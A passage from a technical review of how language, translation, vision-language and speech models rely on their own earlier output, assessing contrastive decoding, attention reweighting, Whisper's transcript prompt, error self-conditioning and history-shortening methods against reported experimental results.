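The last row serves as a control. There is reason to distrust the gains in the left-hand column, because sentences picked for one system's failure on them will tend to look better under almost any change. But subtracting a smaller, weaker model changed the output a great deal and brought no gain on those sentences. Variants that rescaled the scores or reduced the penalty when the model was confident did gain three to four points with the smaller model, still well short of the eleven points in the second row. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from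 removing the source, and not just from changing the output.

The right-hand column shows the losses on sentences that are not hallucinations. If reducing cross-attention gains 11.0 points on hallucinated sentences and loses 2.6 on the others, it raises the overall average only when at least about one sentence in five is a hallucination. Hallucinations are much rarer than that in most uses. Waldendorf and colleagues therefore advise using the method only on sentences that a detector has flagged, and telling users that the repaired translation may still contain errors.

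They also tried adjusting the weight of the subtraction at every token:

$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is a new setting, unrelated to the cutoff, and 0.2 worked best. With that value, the weight is 0.02 when the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.21 when it has a probability of 0.3. Varying the weight this way almost removed the damage to other sentences, which scored 80.6, but hallucinated sentences reached only 61.3.

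Sennrich and colleagues' method, which uses a random source, did better than reducing attention. On the 418-million-parameter model, reduced attention raised COMET on hallucinated sentences from 47.4 to 62.0 but lowered it on the others from 77.4 to 74.3. The random source raised it on hallucinated sentences from 50.0 to 63.8 and did not harm the others, which went from 77.3 to 77.5. The starting scores differ because the two teams used different software, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the three-point loss on the other sentences is not a small difference.

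Detected hallucinations also fell. Across the 19 directions without Pashto, the larger model produced a total of 932 with ordinary decoding and 329 with reduced attention. The detector relied partly on source share as measured by ALTI+, which is close to what the method changes, so the COMET scores are more reliable evidence.

How much the correction helped depended on how well the model knew the language. With the smaller M2M-100, hallucinations fell from 169 to 4 for English to Bengali, but only from 1,465 to 1,111 for English to Pashto. If a model cannot interpret the source or write the target language, reducing the weight on its prefix leaves it with nothing better to rely on. Some repaired translations also still had errors, including one that contained the phrase "ability to plague", which was not in the source, before returning to the correct "along the body".

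These experiments come closer than any training method to isolating the effect of the prefix, because the model and the source stay the same and only the weight of source-free evidence changes. When hallucinations fall by two-thirds, the model must often have extracted enough from the source to do better, but something else outweighed it. The prefix is not solely responsible, however. At the first step, where the prefix is empty, the subtraction penalises openings that are common in general, so part of its effect may come from suppressing stock beginnings.

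### Turning up the attention on the source

Zhang and colleagues also tried strengthening the source directly. Their *attention reweighting* alters the raw attention scores of source tokens before the model converts them into weights:

1. At each step, choose an anchor, the source token that seems to correspond to the word the model is about to write.
2. Give every source token $i$ within a window around the anchor $p$ a boost of $b_i = \omega \exp\left(-\frac{(i-p)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$.
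3. Multiply the token's raw score by $1 + b_i$.

The best settings were an $\omega$ of about 0.5 and a window of nine tokens on each side, with $\sigma$ equal to half the window. The boost is then 0.5 at the anchor, 0.40 three tokens away and 0.07 nine tokens away.

Because the method multiplies raw scores, it increases attention to source tokens that the model already scored highly and can reduce attention to those that were getting little. A raw score of 2 at the anchor becomes 3, which multiplies the token's weight by 2.7 before the weights are scaled to add up to one, but a score of −2 becomes −3, which divides the weight by 2.7. Adding a fixed amount to the scores would avoid this problem.

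Finding the right anchor did not matter much, and the benefit seems to come from putting more weight on the source as a whole. For Chinese to English, BLEU was 11.4 without reweighting. It rose to 11.8 when the anchor advanced one source token per output token, and to 12.5 when the anchor was the source token with the largest measured contribution. Boosting the entire source equally, with no anchor, reached 12.4.

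The table compares reweighting with contrastive decoding on Llama-2-7B-chat. The first two columns show averages over four translation directions, on sentences the team selected because the model made little use of the source. Flores and WMT22 are general test sets, and their results are averages over English to German and Chinese to English.

| | Selected: BLEU | COMET | Flores: BLEU | COMET | WMT22: BLEU | COMET |
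|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 11.38 | 63.88 | 20.55 | 81.30 | 21.60 | 75.90 |
| Contrastive decoding | 12.55 | 67.13 | 20.60 | 81.30 | 21.55 | 75.95 |
| Attention reweighting | 13.44 | 68.58 | 20.85 | 81.35 | 21.90 | 75.95 |

Both methods help on the selected sentences. On ordinary ones they have almost no effect, but they do no harm either. Zhang and colleagues reasonably attribute the small effect to unfaithful translations being rare in the general sets. Annotators judged 100 sentences, all chosen because the uncorrected model had failed on them, and hallucinations fell from 64 to 26 with contrastive decoding and to 25 with reweighting.

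The COMET gains on the selected sentences are uneven across translation directions. More than four-fifths of contrastive decoding's average gain comes from English to Chinese, where it raised COMET from 42.8 to 53.7. The uncorrected model was barely translating into Chinese, with a BLEU score of 3.81.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method that also needs no retraining, which was to put eight example translations into the prompt. The averages on the selected sentences rose to 18.30 BLEU and 76.38 COMET, several times the gain from either correction. This suggests that many of the failures arose because the chatbot was not properly treating the prompt as a translation task, and that eight examples fixed this more effectively than adjusting the balance between source and prefix at every word. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether adding contrastive decoding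 to the examples would help further. One example may be too few, since Sennrich and colleagues found that it did not stop Llama 2 from answering in English when asked for German. Subtracting the prediction made under an instruction to translate into English generally made such answers rarer.

### Pictures as the source

Models that describe pictures have a similar weakness. They mention objects that usually appear in such a scene but are missing from this one. The source is now the picture, together with a question or instruction, and contrastive decoding subtracts a prediction made from a worse picture or none:

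$$\ell(y_t) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{picture}}(y_t) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{worse}}(y_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the *logit*, the raw score of a token before the model converts scores into probabilities. At $\alpha = 1$, this formula ranks tokens exactly as the earlier translation formula does at $a = 0.5$, but the differences between tokens' scores are twice as large.

Contrastive methods differ mainly in how they distort the input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the picture intact and adds a misleading instruction, while self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the picture that the model ranks as least important. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists others that shrink or edit the picture, and one that generates a new picture from the model's hallucinated caption and compares the predictions for the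 two pictures.

*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's predictions with the picture to its predictions with the picture removed altogether. M3ID, a 2024 method, makes the same comparison. *NoLan* recounts a finding from the M3ID work that a model relies less on the picture and hallucinates more as it writes more text. M3ID therefore sets the strength of its correction according to the position in the text.

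To check this, Ren and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5, an open model for pictures and text, answer the 60 questions in LLaVA-Bench. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the picture. Low values mean the picture made little difference.

The picture mattered most for the first token, where the divergence was 1.36. The divergence fell to 0.53 at the second token and rose to 0.97 at the third. After the first token, it declined slowly and unevenly, averaging 0.66 over the second to eighth tokens and 0.43 over the ninth to thirteenth. Ren and colleagues take the low values as a sign that hallucination becomes more likely. However, they did not count hallucinations by position, and thirteen tokens is less than a full sentence of description. Some decline is also normal, as with the falling source share in translation.

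Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, tested the effect of the prefix more directly. They had a model continue a picture description from either a neutral opening or one with extra adjectives and similar details, but no extra objects. The continuations were equally long. The detailed opening raised the share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the picture from 20.00 to 31.67 per cent. But the share of mentioned objects that were false hardly changed, rising from 23.70 to 24.10 per cent. The detailed opening seems to have led the model to name more objects, rather than to invent a larger proportion of them.

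### Where do false objects come from?

Ren and colleagues argue that the model's errors come from its language side rather than its vision. They collected yes-or-no questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, such as whether there is an elephant in the picture, and tested whether its vision component alone could detect the object. It was right 83 per cent of the time, so they concluded that the model detects the object but its language side overrides that information.

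Their other figures are evidence against this conclusion. The vision component had an accuracy of 83.01 per cent, a precision of 83.71 per cent and a recall of 98.33 per cent. Together these imply that about 82 per cent of the questions concerned objects that the model had wrongly said were absent. Answering "present" every time would therefore have scored almost as well. On the remaining questions, where the model had claimed to see something absent, the vision component made the same mistake about 85 per cent of the time. Most people would call these cases hallucinations, and the fault in them seems to lie largely in vision.

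Their second argument is that predictions with and without the picture diverged by 1.20 on average when the model answered correctly, but by only 0.46 when it answered wrongly. That fits the idea that language habits dominate wrong answers, but uncertainty would also explain it. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability without the picture. If a clear picture raises "yes" to 95 per cent, the divergence is 0.49, and if an unclear picture raises it only to 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.02. Models make more mistakes when they are unsure, so mistakes will go with low divergence even if language habits don't cause them.

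Questions that a model answers with its first word are a poor test of whether it relies too much on its own earlier output, because it hasn't written any yet. Testing whether that output causes errors requires longer descriptions.

### Do the gains survive a fair comparison?

Many picture studies compare contrastive decoding with *sampling*, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probability. Sampling is a weak baseline when a question has one right answer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about a mobile phone and correctly gives "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent. Sampling would still answer "yes" 8.8 per cent of the time. A plausibility cutoff of 0.1 removes any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, here 9.12 per cent, so it rules out "yes". The cutoff alone produces this improvement,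 without the contrastive subtraction. *Greedy* decoding, which always takes the most probable word, would also answer "no" without any correction.

Contrastive formulas sharpen the choice between words even without a cutoff, because they multiply the original logits by $1+\alpha$. If the spoiled picture gave every word the same score, the method at $\alpha = 1$ would square the probabilities and rescale them, turning 60 and 40 per cent into 69 and 31. Ren and colleagues report that their method left the model much less uncertain, which they count as an advantage. It also means that their sampled answers came close to greedy ones. Their figures can usefully be compared with Yin and colleagues' greedy results, which are for the same model and the same two sets of yes-or-no questions.

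| Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Everyday photos, random objects | GQA photos, misleading objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.29 | 75.08 |
| NoLan, fixed strength | 86.73 | 80.65 |
| NoLan, adjustable strength | 87.11 | 81.23 |
| Greedy decoding, no correction | 87.1 | 80.9 |

The gain is up to six points over sampling but close to zero over greedy decoding. The rows come from two laboratories whose prompts may have differed, so the comparison gives a strong hint but doesn't prove the result.

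Yin and colleagues also found that running VCD greedily made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets of questions they tested. Accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent on the first set but fell from 80.9 to 78.0 on the second. A noisy picture makes the model answer "no" because it can't detect the object, so subtracting that prediction pushes every answer towards "yes". This helps on questions where the model answers "yes" too rarely and hurts where it already does so too often. Just telling the model to answer "yes" where possible brought similar gains.

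*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to full descriptions of 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the photograph.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
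| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding does best on all three models. The fairest comparison for VCD and SID is the fourth row, which also used sampling with a cutoff of 0.1. Compared with the cutoff alone, the subtraction improved results only for SID on LLaVA and worsened them in the other five cases. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of about the same size. On LLaVA, 51.4 per cent of descriptions contained false objects with noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2 per cent with VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5 per cent.

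From this they conclude that contrastive adjustments carry no information about hallucination, which is too strong a claim for SID. They argue partly that the methods raise the scores of false objects more often than they lower them. But adding the same amount to every word's score has no effect, so the test should be whether real objects gain more than false ones. In their own averages, SID raised real objects more than false ones in all three models (by 0.85 against 0.27 in LLaVA, for example), while VCD favoured false objects in all three.

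Chen and colleagues designed their *CONCOR* test to measure this difference. They showed models 2,000 photographs, each with a choice of five objects, and compared how much each method raised the scores of the correct and incorrect objects before any cutoff was applied. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD favoured the correct object on only 41.6 per cent of questions, compared with 74.7 per cent for SID and 98.3 per cent for AvisC, another method that alters the model's internal view of the picture. Accuracy was 71.1 per cent without correction, 69.2 with VCD, 81.5 with SID and 83.1 with AvisC.

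Those accuracies come from sampled answers, so sharpening may again account for some of the rise. The direction of the adjustments is better evidence, and it suggests that the choice of what to subtract matters a lot. SID corrected 288 answers and made 81 correct answers wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made only 15 wrong. Tripling the strength of the correction accordingly raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2 per cent and lowered SID's to 77.2. Here too, the answer was the first thing the model wrote. No comparable test exists for objects named late in a long description, where the model's own earlier text could cause errors.

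The objection about sampling does not apply to translation. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding with and without their corrections, and both Sennrich and colleagues and Waldendorf and colleagues used beam search for their M2M-100 results, so none of these gains can come from replacing random choices with likely ones. It is still uncertain how far the benefit in translation extends beyond languages the model learned poorly and sentences selected because their translations had failed. Waldendorf and colleagues did not test unfamiliar kinds of text, where Wang and Sennrich had found that about a third of translations were hallucinations and where such a correction would have the most errors to fix.

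## Does it help to hide a model's earlier output from it?

Contrastive decoding gives a model all of its earlier output and then corrects for the influence. In systems that work through a long recording or conversation, a developer can more simply leave out the earlier passages. These systems write in separate passages, such as a stretch of transcript or a reply to a user, and feed the finished ones back to the model, where they act as part of the prefix for the next passage.

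### Whisper's previous transcript

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, is an encoder-decoder model that processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. For a longer recording, the software moves this window along and can give the decoder its transcript of the previous window as a prompt. The prompt may help the model spell a repeated name, such as "Dr Mayr", the same way again, but it also carries any mistakes into the next window.

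Users can switch the prompt off. According to expertspec's *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe*, this may make the text inconsistent between windows, but it makes the model less likely to get stuck repeating itself or to produce timestamps that drift from the audio. The code is from a third-party package, but its wording appears to be OpenAI's own.

The early Whisper code that OpenAI (2022) published also drops the prompt automatically in some cases:

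1. The model transcribes a window, favouring the most probable tokens.
2. If the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, or the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4 when compressed, the software tries again with more random choices. Repetitive text compresses well, so the second check catches loops.
3. If the last attempt used a high level of randomness (a temperature above 0.5), the next window starts without the earlier transcript.

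The model still reads the old transcript during the retries, so if that transcript caused the loop, dropping it helps only from the next window on.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, measured the effect of the prompt. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

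| Recordings | Without previous text | With previous text |
|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM3 (talks) | 3.56 | 3.42 |
| Meanwhile (a comedy show) | 4.61 | 6.16 |
| Kincaid46 (mixed) | 9.45 | 8.72 |
| Rev16 (podcasts) | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Earnings-21 (company calls) | 10.1 | 9.63 |
| Earnings-22 (company calls) | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| CORAAL (interviews) | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| **Average** | **10.2** | **10.0** |

The prompt helped on five of the seven sets. It raised the error rate by a third on Meanwhile, which consists of 64 segments from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*. Across the other six sets, the average error rate fell from 11.2 to 10.7. OpenAI then required the first timestamp to fall within the first second of each window, to stop the model from skipping the opening words. This lowered the error rate on Meanwhile to 5.26, so part of the earlier increase may have come from skipped speech rather than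 copied text.

Word error rate does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones. OpenAI also added the prompt after several other safeguards, including the retries and a check for silence, and these should already prevent many loops. The test therefore shows that earlier text is slightly useful in a system with these safeguards, but not how many loops a user would avoid by switching the prompt off in a system without them.

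Whisper can also fail when it has no earlier transcript to read. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran it on 42 recordings of an empty room, each padded by Whisper to a single window. The large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9 per cent of them. Hiding earlier windows cannot prevent such errors. Zolkepli also points out that vLLM, software that many companies use to run models, does not offer the setting.

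Loops within a single window may start with how the model reads the audio. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) tested this on 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat itself. Interfering with self-attention, through which the decoder reads its own text, had no measurable effect. Targeting one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, which read the audio, reduced repetition by 78.1 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that repetitive translations draw on the same few source tokens at every step. Self-attention may still play a role, because other components may take over when one is disabled.

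*WhisperX* (2023) reduced repeated phrases by cutting recordings at points chosen by a separate speech detector. This changes which audio the model receives, so it does not test whether hiding earlier output helps. In the same paper, wav2vec 2.0, which does not use its own previous words to produce a transcript, repeated phrases far less than Whisper but got more words wrong.

### Errors that breed errors in long tasks

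In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −30, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 14 and −16. The models had to reply with only the total, without working it out in writing first.

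The task requires no planning and no outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If a model's accuracy stayed at $p$ on every turn, its chance of a flawless run would fall to one half after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns, which is 69 turns for an accuracy of 99 per cent. In fact, accuracy fell as the task went on. This measure of accuracy covers only the latest addition, so a wrong total inherited from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake.

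One possible explanation is that models may perform worse with a long history, whatever it contains. Another is that their own mistakes may make further mistakes more likely. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of these replies that were wrong, kept the history the same length, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

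Both explanations were right. After a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. Each increase in the share of wrong replies in the history lowered accuracy further. The researchers call the second effect *self-conditioning*. It resembles exposure bias, but the errors are in whole replies rather than single tokens.

Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters and including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a history full of wrong answers works like a set of examples. Language models are good at continuing the pattern of examples in their prompt, and larger models are better at it.

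Reasoning before answering did remove the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. These models reason afresh on each turn, and the history does not include their reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers. The models seem to have avoided the errors by ignoring their earlier output, although training that rewards correct results may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

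Ordinary models prompted to work step by step still lost accuracy as the share of errors rose. Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, which limits how much they can read at once. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved with these checks and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in them.

The simplest remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. With this *sliding window*, Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer, and the gain grew as the window shrank. The task is ideal for this remedy because the model needs only the last total from the history. But the window cannot correct a last total that is already wrong, because the model still has to see it. A shorter window also removes old errors and shortens the history at the same time, so this result alone does not show whether the errors or the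 length was hurting performance.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed attempts by AI agents and estimate that an earlier mistake led to later ones in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent may repeat a mistake because it still lacks the knowledge to avoid it, and someone reading the record cannot always tell whether the agent lacked that knowledge or copied its earlier output.

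### What a short history loses

In many long tasks, a model needs to see more of its earlier output than its last answer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Some codes reappeared after five steps and others after 300. If the model could see only the last ten turns, it could still keep count but could not recognise a code from 40 steps earlier.

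Serval added text to the model's input instead of removing any, and scored each part of the task separately. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without added text, but with a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs and gave the wrong count in 5,072 of 8,000 replies. The error rate for copying and adding was 0.77 per cent without the block and 0.58 per cent with it. Given the margin of uncertainty, the block may have done some harm to copying and adding, but clearly much less than to counting.

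Useful text caused a similar problem. A list of the codes already seen cut errors in recognising duplicates to about a quarter of their usual rate, but the model again lost count in every run. A developer who tested only whether the model recognised duplicates would have thought the list helped.

In another experiment, Serval let the model run for about 100 steps, then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually at the next step. The model was thus using its earlier replies as its memory of the count, so hiding them would have removed that memory along with the error.

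The reminder also worked when irrelevant text came before every record. The table covers runs of 200 steps.

| Added before each record | Runs with a counting error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral phrase of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |

The third row shows that adding a few words in the right place is not enough to explain why the reminder worked. Giving the reminder only once, after the first error, was much less reliable. The model lost count in 15 of those runs. It returned to the correct count and kept it to the end in only four of them, and in five others it never had the right count again.

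A short, exact statement of what matters may therefore work better than keeping or deleting all of the earlier output. In this experiment, the statement came from a program that had the correct count. For a user's preferences or the plot of a story, there may be no source outside the model for a correct statement. The experiments also used only one artificial task, and these results come from one small model.

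### Earlier replies in real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested several ways of shortening the history in 350 real conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations had five to ten rounds each, on topics that included programming, science, business and creative writing. Four models wrote new replies to the users' messages: Qwen3-4B, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2.

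A fifth model, GPT-5, compared each reply with one written from the full history. It judged which was better and which stayed closer to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models had "comparable" results with the shorter and full histories.

| What the model could read besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
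| The last message and reply only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages but no replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries did best, often beating the full history, and shortened the models' new replies by about a quarter. Removing every earlier reply lowered quality somewhat. "Comparable" is a generous term here because it includes cases where the full history won significantly more often, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than ten percentage points.

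One conversation shows how a summary can help. A user asked for a function that divides a table of texts into segments, and later for a different function for testing Hebrew sentences. With the full history, the model mostly rewrote the first function and never produced the second. When a one-sentence summary replaced the 36,000 characters of old code, the model wrote the second function. It could tell from the summary what had already happened, but no longer had the old code to copy from.

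GPT-5 classified 36.4 per cent of the users' later messages as new requests that made sense without the earlier conversation. Another 30.5 per cent gave specific feedback on an earlier reply, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1 per cent referred back without specific feedback. Removing the earlier replies makes little difference for new requests, so the average over all messages understates how much it worsens answers to the others. When GPT-5.2 answered follow-up messages without seeing the earlier replies, its answers won only about 30 per cent of comparisons.

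Huang and colleagues took the earlier replies in this test from the original conversations, so the models being tested had not written them. When they repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history, GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek-trained model did better with those replies removed, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full history. The result for the DeepSeek-trained model is uncertain, because the full history did slightly better when the judge saw only final answers, without the model's reasoning.

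The use of a model as the judge is a limitation, although GPT-5 agreed with one of the researchers on 74 of 80 quality comparisons. In the main test, the judge also read the full conversation, so long histories could have distracted it too. A second version of the judge, which read only the users' messages, often rated replies written without the model's earlier replies as comparable to those written with them. Neither version counted unsupported statements, so a reply could win by being shorter and more relevant without being more faithful.

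### Early assumptions

Mathematics problems can be scored without a judge because their answers are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues recount an experiment from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split ordinary word problems into pieces and revealed them one message at a time. All 15 models tested did substantially worse this way than when given the whole problem at once. Laban and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models assuming missing details and attempting a final answer too early.

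Suppose a user first asks what Anna pays for apples at two euros a kilo, and only later adds that she buys three kilos and has a one-euro coupon. A model that assumes one kilo will answer "two euros". If it then subtracts the coupon from its own answer, it gets one euro instead of the correct five. Unsupported passages within a single reply seem to start and continue in much the same way.

Huang and colleagues ran 103 of these split problems with and without the models' earlier replies. Removing the replies partly restored accuracy. In the recovered cases, the researchers found details that a model had invented early on and kept using, and one faulty line of reasoning that had led a model to declare the problem impossible.

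This is good evidence that earlier replies can hurt, but the test problems favour removing them because the user's messages together contain everything needed for the answer. The replies can add only the model's own working. In other conversations, the model may need its earlier replies. For example, if a user writes "the second one is not working" about a list of references, the model has to see the list. The recovery was also only partial, so part of the difficulty must come from receiving the problem in pieces.

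### Copied errors or long histories?

Removing replies makes the history shorter as well as cleaner, so either change could explain an improvement. The mathematics test and the sliding window both have this weakness. The planted errors of Sinha and colleagues and the altered count in the ledger avoid it because they keep the length constant.

Serval also looked at the opposite case, a long history without errors. At steps where the model had made no earlier mistake of any kind, its error rate in recognising duplicates still rose from about 0.1 per cent in the first half of the ledger to 1.3 per cent in the second, though the later figure rests on only five errors. Copying earlier mistakes cannot explain this rise, but the length of the history may not be the only cause either. The codes that returned after 300 steps could appear only late in the ledger, and the list of codes to remember kept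 growing.

Huang and colleagues first used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find replies in real conversations where GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from its earlier replies. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3 per cent), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. In one example, a user switched from one method of plotting data to another, and the model kept a setting that suited only the first. The most common problem was that the model kept to an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed it.

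They then replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia text or computer code of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 regenerate the 96 replies in the three most common categories. None of the new replies had the original problem, so they conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused it, not their length.

The test supports that conclusion less strongly than the perfect score suggests. A model cannot carry over a false fact about a novel if the reply containing it is gone, so the problem was almost certain to disappear. The 96 replies were also selected because they had gone wrong. Some would probably have been fine on a second attempt with the original history, but Huang and colleagues do not report results for such a retry. The test also does not show whether a model copies more readily when the history is long. To test that, the researchers would have to keep a misleading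 reply in place and vary the amount of harmless text around it.

One reply from this test suggests that models treat their earlier replies differently from other text. GPT-5.2 mistook the inserted text for its own, writing that something had gone wrong "in my earlier replies" and calling them "unrelated garbage text". Models trained on conversations have presumably learned that their previous replies are usually a good starting point, which would explain why models rely on them even when they are wrong.

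### Choosing when to leave replies out

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others do not, Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide for each message. It estimates the probability $P$ that the judge would prefer a reply written with the full history. It then subtracts a charge for length:

$$S = P - \lambda \frac{l}{\bar{l}}$$

Here $l$ is the length of the earlier replies, $\bar{l}$ is the average length and $\lambda$ sets the size of the length penalty. The system includes the replies only if $S$ reaches a threshold. For example, suppose a message has $P = 0.6$, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. If the earlier replies are of average length, $S$ is 0.5 and the system includes them. If they are twice as long, $S$ is 0.4 and the system leaves them out.

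With GPT-5.2, this kept more than 99 per cent of the performance of the full history while using 87 per cent of the tokens. A more aggressive setting saved 38 to 49 per cent of the tokens across the four models, and the replies were at least as good as those with the full history on 88 to 93 per cent of messages. That figure overstates how well the classifier works, because whenever it keeps the full history, the result is presumably a tie.

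The classifier was not very good at predicting which history the judge would prefer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases it found with the share of cases it flagged that were correct, was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. No single feature of a conversation, including whether the message was a new request, was a statistically significant predictor. The classifier learned from the judge's preferences, so it can save tokens and avoid distracting replies, but it was not trained to detect false ones.

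## What does weaker reliance on the prefix cost in translation quality?

A source sentence often has several good translations, so the model has to use its prefix to get agreement, word order and consistent wording right, and to keep track of what it has already said. For example, "Yesterday I sold the car" can become "Gestern habe ich das Auto verkauft" or "Ich habe gestern den Wagen verkauft". "Auto" and "Wagen" both mean "car" but take different articles, so only "Auto" fits after "das". After "Gestern", the verb has to come before "ich", and the model must not write "gestern" again later. If an earlier sentence called the car a "Wagen", a reader will expect the same word here.

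### Words that need the prefix

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, tested what happens when the prefix has less influence on a translation model. They used a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of its translation and updates it with every word. Each update adds a contribution from the source to one from the prefix, so the team could shrink either one while the model translated from Chinese into English.

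Halving the prefix's contribution made most translations run on until they hit the length limit, which was three times the length of the source. One translation, about exports from Guangdong province, ended in "the export of the export of the export of". Halving the source's contribution instead made translations shorter, more fluent and less complete.

Weakening the prefix made translations less complete as well as less fluent, although Tu and colleagues had expected completeness to improve. The model translated some words repeatedly and never reached others. Its running summary of the prefix also records which parts of the source it has already translated, so with a weaker summary it lost track of what it had translated. However, the model had been trained with a full-strength prefix and had no chance to adapt to a weaker one.

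Tu and colleagues reason that content words, such as "exports", should depend mainly on the source, and function words, such as "of" after "is fond", mainly on the prefix. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) provides some support. When the researchers altered a model's attention to the source, function words stayed in the output more often than content words. But when they removed all attention to the source, only 9 per cent of function words stayed, and all of those were commas. Even function words such as "of" therefore depend partly on the source, and the two kinds of word differ only in degree.

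A penalty that treats every word alike can therefore damage grammar. Contrastive decoding, for example, lowers the scores of words that are also likely without the source. Suppose a model is translating a sentence about a woman who likes dogs and has written "She is fond". It gives "of" a probability of 0.90 both with and without the source, and "dogs" 0.02 with the source and 0.0001 without. At the usual penalty weight of 0.5, "of" scores −0.05 and "dogs" scores 0.69, so the output becomes "She is fond dogs". A plausibility cutoff would prevent this particular mistake, because "dogs" is far less likely than "of" before the penalty.

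Tu and colleagues' remedy, the *context gate*, sets the balance afresh for each word:

$$t_i = f\big((1-z_i)\circ c_i^{\text{prefix}} + z_i \circ c_i^{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the updated summary, $f$ is the network's update function, and the two $c_i$ are the contributions from the prefix and the source. The gate $z_i$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each entry in the summary, and the circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. A small network computes the gate from the source, the previous summary and the last word written. Where the gate is 0.8, the model multiplies the source's contribution by 0.8 and the prefix's by 0.2.

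By better controlling the balance between the input and the prefix, the gate raised the average BLEU score on three test sets from 28.32 to 30.61. Two people compared 200 translations with and without it. On average, they found the gated version more faithful in 30 per cent of cases and less faithful in 18 per cent. They found it more fluent in 29 per cent and less fluent in 19 per cent.

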